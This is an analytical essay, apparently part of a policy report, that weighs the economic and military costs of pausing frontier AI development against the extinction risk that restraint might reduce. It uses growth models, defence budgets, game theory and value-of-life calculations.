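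The rest of the money could go to messy jobs that resist automation, to scarce inputs such as land and energy, or to what Imas calls the relational sector. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines this sector as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. If buyers instead wanted far more of anything that became cheap, so that $\sigma$ was above 1, the share of automated goods would rise and growth would speed up.

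Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who thinks a mass-market economy must decline after full automation because the workers who lose their wages are also its customers. But that income would go to the owners of the machines, and demand would fail only if they neither spent nor invested it. Investment may be the weaker point, since firms won't build factories unless they expect customers. The Korea Times op-ed predicts that the data-centre boom will end in a crash, which would make lenders and investors more cautious just when rapid growth would require their money.

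For the forgone growth to be large, cyberattacks carried out with AI would have to do little economic damage. The bottleneck argument gives a reason to doubt this. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that improving one link does little for a chain, but breaking one can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering might barely raise GDP yet let a criminal hack the financial system or a virology lab.

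Finally, AI would have to automate research and development and set off explosive technological progress. Research has its own weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Jones writes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Many experiments also take time that more thinking can't shorten. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however quickly AI designed the drug.

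If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The joint chance is higher than that, because AI that could run a research laboratory would probably also speed up automation elsewhere and attract investment. Growth above 10% also may not need all five conditions. If capital became productive enough, machines that replaced workers could produce such growth without explosive research.

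Moll and Imas also reject the comparison between AI and a million new workers added to the economy. They attribute the high forecasts mainly to AI insiders extrapolating from their own surroundings, and mention motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory as other possible explanations. They warn that GDP may miss part of AI's benefit to people, so a small loss of GDP under restraint could accompany a larger loss of welfare.

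### The bet

Moll has bet $40,000 on his view, against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August. Moll loses if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each bet $25,000 on fast growth, against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho.

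At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance, which suggests that Moll puts the chance below 20% and MacAskill puts it above. The bet only loosely tests the argument Moll made with Imas. Growth of 12% in 2032 would contradict their claim, but Moll would still win. He would also win if governments agreed to a pause that prevented the acceleration, because the terms make no exception for a pause.

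### If AI automates the bottlenecks too

Optimists reply that weak links matter only while people are still doing them. Bayesian Investor agrees with much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the GATE model passes 30% a year with only about 50 to 70% of tasks automated. The modellers were surprised to see such large effects so far short of full automation.

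The house-building formula shows how this can happen. Suppose machines can do part of all work in practically unlimited amounts, and every worker they replace moves to the rest. If people still do a share $w$ of the original work, output rises by a factor of $1/w^2$ when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Automating 29% of work then doubles output. Doubling over 15 years means growth of 4.7% a year, about the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest. Growth of 10% a year over the same period makes an economy 4.2 times as large, which requires automating 51% of the work. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the two thresholds rise to 50% and 76%.

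The formula favors high growth estimates because it assumes that machines are almost free, and that workers retrain instantly and are as good at their new jobs as the people already there. It leaves out ordinary productivity growth, which would add a little. Still, it suggests that the difference between 5% and 10% growth could depend on whether machines take over about a third of the work or half of it by the early 2040s. Economists who are confident that growth will stay in single digits have to believe that people will keep doing a large part of essential work for that long, or that machines will be too scarce or costly to replace them. A forecast of 30% requires AI and robots to take over most physical and mental work within about 15 years, and investors to pay for enough of them.

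Both sides agree that fully automating the production of goods and research could cause explosive growth. They disagree about when this could happen, and historical data can't resolve that disagreement if AI departs from past trends.

### What restraint would cost on this view

If Acemoglu is right, governments have little economic reason to refuse restraint. In an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the US, his 0.71% comes to roughly $210 billion a year by the tenth year. The loss would be smaller than that, because the figure includes gains from today's models, which restraint would leave in use. Jones thinks weak links delay AI's large gains but may bring its dangers forward. If so, an early pause would give up little growth and could prevent a lot of harm.

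The case for modest losses is weaker for a long halt. Jones and Tonetti find that 87% of past TFP growth depended on automating new tasks, which suggests that a cap lasting decades could seriously reduce growth if it kept machines from taking on new kinds of work. The cap would not stop all automation, since firms could still find new uses for existing AI and engineers could still improve other machines.

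A pause could also forgo a lot of output under the baseline of 4 to 5% growth. If it held growth to 2% instead of 4.5%, output in the $30 trillion economy would be 4.7% lower after two years, a gap of about $1.5 trillion in that year. This assumes that all the extra growth depends on new frontier models. With the "long and variable lags" that Moll and Imas expect, much of the growth in those two years would instead come from models that firms already have, and the early losses would be smaller. But if all the extra growth did depend on new models, a ten-year delay like the one in Plan A would leave yearly output more than a fifth lower by the end, a gap of about $10 trillion. A government could reject every forecast of double-digit growth and still consider that loss too large.

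## The case that the greatest loss would be military

A government that accepted Acemoglu's growth figures would expect to lose less than 1% of output through restraint, but it could still refuse for fear that a rival with better AI would defeat or coerce it. Losing a war may end a country's independence, while slower growth usually still leaves it richer each year than the year before.

The US government already reasons this way. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced frontier models "without delay". He justifies the hurry partly by citing competitors' military AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious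 governance to fast adoption. Chinese intentions are less clear. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but that doesn't show how highly he values a military lead.

### Four routes from AI to military power

AI can help an army get more from its existing troops and weapons by searching satellite images for targets, shortening the time between a report and an order, and letting one operator control many drones. These gains depend on adoption at least as much as on newer models. Trump's memorandum gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that their staff can use models as good as those the public already has. Funding also limits adoption. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) points out that commands mostly pay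 for AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran has drained those accounts. His company, Onebrief, sells such software, so he has a financial interest in making this argument. If he is right, US forces could keep improving for some time during a freeze on new models by adopting existing ones.

**Cyber operations.** An AI that finds software flaws better than people could let a state break into an enemy's networks without building new factories or weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that power and water systems often run for years with known flaws because operators can't easily shut them down for repairs. In one example, hackers make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. Having the newest model probably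 matters more for cyber operations than for existing forces, because an attacker can use it as soon as it is ready, and a defender with an older model may miss the flaws it finds.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation. Possible results include sensors that can detect submerged submarines and missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Militaries would still have to test and build whatever the AI designed.

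**A larger economy.** Faster growth pays for larger forces. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the US defence budget at 3.22% of GDP. Suppose two equal economies both spend that share, and one grows 15% a year for ten years while the other grows 3%:

$$1.15^{10}\approx 4.0\qquad 1.03^{10}\approx 1.3\qquad \frac{1.15^{10}}{1.03^{10}}\approx 3.0$$

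The faster-growing economy ends up three times as large, with three times the defence budget. The table also includes a milder case, close to the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest for an economy with AI.

| Growth of the two economies | Faster one larger after 2 years by | After 5 years | After 10 years | Share of GDP the slower one needs to match its rival's defence budget in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
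| 15% and 3% | 25% | 74% | 201% | 9.7% |
| 4.5% and 2% | 5% | 13% | 27% | 4.1% |

The slower state could match its rival fairly easily in the second row but only with great difficulty in the first, judging by the 5% of GDP that Trump asks NATO allies to spend. Even in the first row, forces would diverge more slowly than budgets, because armies keep their weapons for decades. Over the ten years, the faster state would have spent about twice as much as the slower one, not three times as much. The gap disappears if both economies speed up together.

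### Decisive advantage

Some writers think AI could give a state a decisive military advantage, meaning that rivals could neither resist nor deter it. Aschenbrenner makes the boldest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years that included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

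He then supposes that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would bring more than ten years' worth of new technology, so a state two or three years ahead would have a lead as large as the coalition's. The conclusion depends heavily on that rate. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a three-year lead would be worth six years of ordinary progress, which is useful but far smaller than the coalition's lead.

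Aschenbrenner doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow these developments.

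The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue rivals but not escape nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", which would let it escape retaliation too. They advise against trying for a monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, by hacking the training run or even bombing the data centre. They note that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think the threat of sabotage already deters attempts at an AI monopoly, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, states would give up less through restraint than Aschenbrenner supposes, because rivals might have prevented a monopoly anyway.

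All of them doubt that an agreement would last. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without inspections each side would fear the other's secret work. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", since a state that broke it might win before anyone could respond. He would still accept some delay, and wants the US to build a comfortable lead partly so that it can use some of that lead, perhaps six months, to make its systems safe.

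These ideas have reached military circles. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a journal of the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such talk makes the race more likely. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the 2024 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A government that believed its survival depended on a few months' lead would be unlikely to loosen those controls.

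### Why nobody has an accepted price

Military advantage is relative, so estimating the value of an AI lead requires forecasting what rivals would do with and without restraint. Much of the value also probably lies in unlikely but extreme outcomes, so small disagreements about probability can change the estimate enormously. Suppose a lead in AI makes a catastrophic defeat in the next ten years less likely by 0.1 percentage points, and defeat would cost a $30 trillion economy one year's output. The lead is then worth $30 billion. If it lowers the chance by five points and defeat would cost ten years' output, the lead is worth $15 trillion, or 500 times as much. No historical record shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

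Some leaders would also refuse to give up their country's independence for any benefit. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials in a close race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

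### What military budgets can and can't measure

Military spending can at least be measured in dollars. The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. In the table below, MeriTalk provides the AI and cyber figures, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) provides the drone figure.

| Request for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Main contents |
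|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", plus targeting and command software |
| Drones and defences against them | $75 billion | Mostly a huge increase for one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group |
| Cyber | $20.5 billion | Defence against intruders and more secure networks |

The drone request is about three times the 2026 level, according to *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026). The working group's funding alone would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but only $1 billion of that is in the regular budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the other $53.6 billion includes $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion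 for counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion of it is for "collaborative autonomy", which has the most obvious connection to better AI.

The AI arsenal is a closer proxy because it would fund secure data centres and supercomputers. But MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort, while *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal initiative in fiscal 2027.

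Congress may not provide most of this money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the $46 billion and the $53.6 billion are both part of a $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, considers such a bill unlikely after the November midterm elections. *Defense, 2027* summarises the Senate committee's own bill, which has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The committee mainly objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, so the lower figure doesn't mean senators consider the weapons nearly worthless.

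ExecutiveGov reports that, according to Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones and autonomous systems if Congress refuses the funding. This suggests that the Pentagon values these systems more than the weapons it would cancel, but it doesn't show how much more.

Even a budget that Congress had passed in full would measure what a state pays for a capability, which can be far more or less than the capability is worth. Most drones and data centres would remain useful under restraint, so their cost isn't a loss. Budgets also leave out most of the cost of frontier models, because private companies pay to train them and the armed forces buy access. US spending can't show relative power without a comparable figure for China.

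### Stopping alone and stopping together

A state gives up much more by stopping while its rival continues than by stopping when its rival also stops. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows this with a game in which two equal states can each build superintelligence or stop. Winning is worth $W$, and losing is worth $-W$. The winner loses control of its AI with probability $q$, in which case both states lose $D$. If neither builds, both get zero. The table gives the payoffs for $W=10$ and $D=90$.

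| What the two states do | Payoff at 5% risk | Payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| This state stops, its rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| This state builds, its rival stops | +5 | −10 |

Stopping alone is a state's worst choice whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. The state loses the contest if the rival's AI works, and it suffers along with everyone else if the rival loses control. If both stop, neither gains an advantage, and both avoid the risk of losing control.

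At 5% risk, each state would still like to cheat, because building alone pays 5 and stopping pays nothing. At 20% it wouldn't, even if it were sure of getting away with it. The incentive to cheat on a partner who has stopped disappears when

$$q>\frac{W}{W+D}$$

which is 10% here. If winning were worth as much as losing control would cost, the threshold would be 50%.

The essay quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who objects that nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack can fire back, while a state that has stopped building AI could not if its rival secretly finished first. The essay's answer is that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. That is correct when each side can be sure the other has stopped, but Ash's concern applies when it can't. With the same payoffs, a state facing a 20% risk should stop only if it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below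 56%. At 12% risk, that figure falls to 19%. Better inspections could therefore reduce the expected military loss from an agreement without changing its limits.

The payoff of zero for mutual restraint is a simplification that leaves out lost growth and treats relative power as fixed, although states could still compete in building drones and adopting existing models. A leading state would also give up its better chance of winning. If it had a 70% chance of winning in the same game, it would prefer a race to mutual restraint whenever it put the risk of losing control below about 4%.

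## The case that restraint is cheap for the risk it removes

The estimates of lost growth so far leave out the disaster that restraint is meant to prevent. Governments already put a monetary value on reducing smaller risks of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. By the same valuation, even a small chance that AI kills everyone could justify giving up a lot of output.

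### What removing a 1% risk is worth

US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. The figure is a price for reducing small risks spread over many people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Jones (2025) applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. People would pay more than a year's income because they have, on average, about 40 years of life to lose. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. This estimate counts only people alive today.

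Jones supports the calculation with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He thinks many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%.

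The comparison is a weaker guide to politics. Much of the loss came from people staying at home to avoid a disease that was already killing their neighbours, and they may be less willing to accept such a loss because of a disputed forecast about AI. On the other hand, Covid mostly killed old people, and human extinction would take far more years of life from the average victim.

### From a price per life to a share of GDP

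The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, but spending might remove only part of it. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Each additional dollar buys less safety, while each further cut in consumption hurts more. Jones calculates the share of GDP at which the benefit of spending slightly more equals the harm from consuming slightly less.

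| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | none |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most a tenth of the risk | none |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations with random values, including risks between 0 and 2%. The average result was spending of 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs resulted in no spending.

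These shares look too high even at the $10 million Jones assigns to a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person. The equations seem to include ten years of spending in the effect on risk but only one year in the cost. Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% would then be the right answer for a 10% risk and the 8.3% for a 5% risk, and a 1% risk would justify no spending.

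That correction makes the result depend heavily on how well safety spending works. If spending a year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected model would recommend spending about 1.4% of GDP a year. Jones's more cautious claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, therefore holds only if safety work is effective or the risk is well above 1%. The correction doesn't affect the price of $100,000 for removing a 1% risk, because that figure doesn't depend on the model.

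Jones also asks how much to spend on safety while development continues, and suggests a tax on AI chips as one way to fund it. The cost of restraint would instead be lost output. Even if removing the risk is worth a great deal, safety research might remove it for less than restraint would.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks the reverse question of how large a risk of extinction people should accept for much faster growth. In his simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. If each year of running it brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, people should switch it off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. According to surveys, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today, and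 that multiple rises as people get richer.

How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists often write the benefit of consumption as

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is consumption, $\bar u$ sets the basic value of being alive, and a higher $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses value faster. At $\gamma=1$ the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. At $\gamma=2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows when people should switch the AI off.

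| | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end, compared with today | 55 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Total risk of extinction accepted | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The left-hand column shows the 1-in-3 gamble that Jones reports for logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$), and he calls such models "remarkably unconcerned" with extinction. At $\gamma=2$, a year of life is worth 6 units at today's consumption, 6.9 after a tenfold rise in income, and never more than 7. Someone with these preferences has little reason to risk death for further growth, even infinite growth. At $\gamma=1$, the value of a year of life has no upper limit, so infinite growth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

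The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because years of life gained can be weighed directly against years lost. Suppose AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted their own future by 1% a year. The discounted length of a life would rise from 50 years to about 67, which would justify a risk of up to 25% even if extra consumption were worth almost nothing. A high $\gamma$ therefore weakens the objection that restraint forgoes growth, but not Bostrom's objection about lives lost to delay.

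### Adding a pause

Jones's planner can only run the AI or leave it off. "The AI Dilemma", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends his paper, adds the option of pausing to work on safety. In its main example, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Pausing holds growth to 2% for six months and lowers the yearly risk afterward to 0.95% or 0.9%.

In most of the modeled cases, the pause did slightly more harm than good. It helped only when extra consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while losses were around 0.4%. A pause does worse when people care less about extra consumption because they would run this AI for less time anyway. At $\gamma=2$ they would run it for only about five years, at a total risk of about 5%, so cutting that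 risk by a tenth lowers it by half a percentage point.

The post then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. A five-year pause would lower it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. The post originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the discount rate was low or consumption kept much of its value. A correction added in August 2025 reports that the code had stopped at a locally best answer instead of searching for the best one overall. New code found that some pause was optimal in cases the old code had missed. The post still includes the old table, whose finding that a pause is rarely worthwhile is unreliable.

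### What AI customers would lose

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much a delay could improve safety and what AI companies' customers would give up for it. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A company divides its compute among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling without delaying any stage by more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

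In Gan's most cautious policy, the company stops development for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. Its compute doubles every six months, so it has four times as much by the end of the year. It can then repeat the original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for more safety research. Customers get no service until month 30.

They lose all of the service value in the first two years but only 13% of it over five years, because most of the value comes later, when models are better and compute is more plentiful. The risk of catastrophe, meaning permanent loss of control of AI, is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% assumes that safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario, the lowest productivity at which both promises hold. At the main scenario's productivity, the risk is 2%.

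If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as in the main scenario, a policy with smaller losses would be enough. The company would stop for 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value and about half of two-year value. The remaining risk would again be 8%. If productivity is below 57% of the main scenario's, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so the regulator doesn't know which case applies.

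The other inputs aren't measurements either, but judgments by the AI Futures Project: the 75% risk, the 18 months, and the estimate that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40%, from which Gan calculates the productivity of safety research. He notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. When he reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and a matching ceiling for each, the required productivity stayed the same. All the dangers in the model shrink in proportion, so for the same 13% loss the cautious policy would lower a 10% risk to about 0.6%, removing about nine percentage points instead of 67.

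The 13% is a share of the value of AI services, which is much smaller than GDP. Gan doesn't convert risk into money, and he leaves the rival's behaviour to other papers, including one on agreements between countries.

### What MIRI's treaty and Plan A would preserve

Scher and colleagues accept that MIRI's treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. To limit those costs, they would exempt AI built for specific purposes, such as self-driving cars, and leave existing models in use. They also want the research ban to be narrow, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work it would cover. They argue for stopping early because once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what companies train.

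Models trained under the treaty's limit might also be better than today's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two years before the treaty took effect, a legal training run could match one that needs nine times as much compute today, which is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 needed. Once in force, the treaty's research ban would slow further gains.

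The treaty's drafters think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and note that governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. At $10 million a life, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million a person, or nearly 12 years of GDP. The treaty might not remove all of that risk, since its drafters admit that secret projects could defeat it. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

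Plan A's supporters expect extraordinary growth even with restraint. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and he argued that people can enjoy the abundance only if they avoid the risks. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote from the scenario, in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. According to the footnote, growth would be faster without the agreed limits on AI and robots.

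If that forecast is right, then by Jones's reasoning people lose very little from the delay. At $\gamma=2$, someone 200 times as rich as today already has all but a tiny fraction of the benefit of extra consumption. This holds only for people the money reaches, though. Rodriguez and Cox write that just 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, and the plan relies on a "Citizen's Dividend" to share out the gains. The growth forecast is also far above GATE's 30% a year, which would make the world economy about 14 times as large in a decade.

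### When the risk is small or the pause does little

Dividing the output a person would lose by $10 million gives the reduction in risk that would make up for the loss. A reduction of 0.85 percentage points would make up for losing one year of today's output. The table shows the reduction needed for the two-year pause in the first section and for some longer halts, using a 5% discount rate. For the longer halts, it counts only output lost before the halt ends.

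| Restraint | Loss, in years of today's output | Risk reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause, then quick catch-up | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| Two-year pause without catch-up, first ten years | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Two-year pause without catch-up, all future years | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Ten years at 2% growth instead of 4.5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Ten years at 2% growth instead of 15% | 8.5 | 7.2 |
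| Thirty years at 2% growth instead of 4.5% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Thirty years at 2% growth instead of 15% | 145 | 123 |

If the total risk is 0.1%, only the pause with quick catch-up is worth its cost, and only if it removes nearly two-thirds of the risk. A pause that lowers a 1% risk by a tenth is worth no more than one that eliminates a 0.1% risk, because both remove 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, every option in the table except the last could be worth its cost, though the ten-year halt at 15% growth would have to remove more than 70% of the risk.

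In the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma uses another method and estimates a cost within the table's range. He compares an economy with autonomous AI agents to one that uses AI only as a tool. Safety or other benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for forgoing the agents until 2045. If each life is valued at $10 million, restraint would have to reduce risk by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

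In the last row, the halt would have to reduce risk by more than 100 percentage points to be justified, which is impossible. That result comes from assuming that an extra dollar of consumption is worth as much to someone 66 times as rich as people today. At $\gamma=2$ the lost consumption would be worth far less, and a halt could still make sense. The row for losses in all future years has a different bias, because it counts the output that people not yet born would lose but ignores the chance that extinction would prevent their births.

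A badly designed limit could even increase the danger. Gan also calculates the effects of several rules if safety research achieved nothing, again starting from a 75% risk.

| Rule | Change in risk of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 |
| Strict limit on compute for capability research | +5.4 |
| Researchers may use only models at least 21 months old | +16.8 |

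In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, so slower progress prolongs the exposure. An early pause helps because the first model is fairly safe and the company's compute keeps growing during the pause, which lets the company pass through the more dangerous stages faster afterward. He warns that this benefit could disappear if a rapid advance is itself especially dangerous.

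Governments can also learn how large the risk is by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who learns about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass. Expanding it may be irreversible, while waiting delays the gains. They find that the regulator can best protect against the worst case by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

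Until such evidence arrives, the average risk depends mostly on the high estimates. Suppose a government thinks the risk is probably 0.1% but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the 10% estimate.

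## How much growth depends on new frontier models

If most of AI's future growth could come from existing models, states would lose little output by stopping work on new ones. Few people have tried to estimate the split. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked an online forum for such an analysis after finding no great one. The post suggests that once frontier training stopped, developers could still lightly retrain existing models with perhaps a hundredth of the original compute each year, write better software around them and run data centres more efficiently. Companies could also reorganise their work to use AI better.

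One investor has modelled a pause directly, but mainly for its effect on share prices.

### Three paths to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) project the US economy at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI, without assigning probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper, and some of the inputs come from data on how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic benefits if investors expect AI to be very productive, although its chief executive wants to slow development. Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse it.

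| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
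| GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The dollar figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper. Most of the spread comes from the first three rows, which multiply together much as in Acemoglu's calculation:

$$\text{TFP gain}\approx 0.6\times m\times d\times a$$

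Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ is the share of tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is adoption, and $a$ is the natural logarithm of the productivity gain (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios). In the substantial scenario the formula gives $0.6\times0.30\times0.40\times0.45$, or about 3.2%. From the modest to the extreme scenario, $m$ rises by a factor of 2.5, $d$ by a factor of three and $a$ by a factor of about 2.7. Together these increases make the productivity gain given by the formula twenty times as large.

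GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes machines useful for more work, so firms buy more of them. The GDP gain also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21% above the path without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 43% above it if firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged price.

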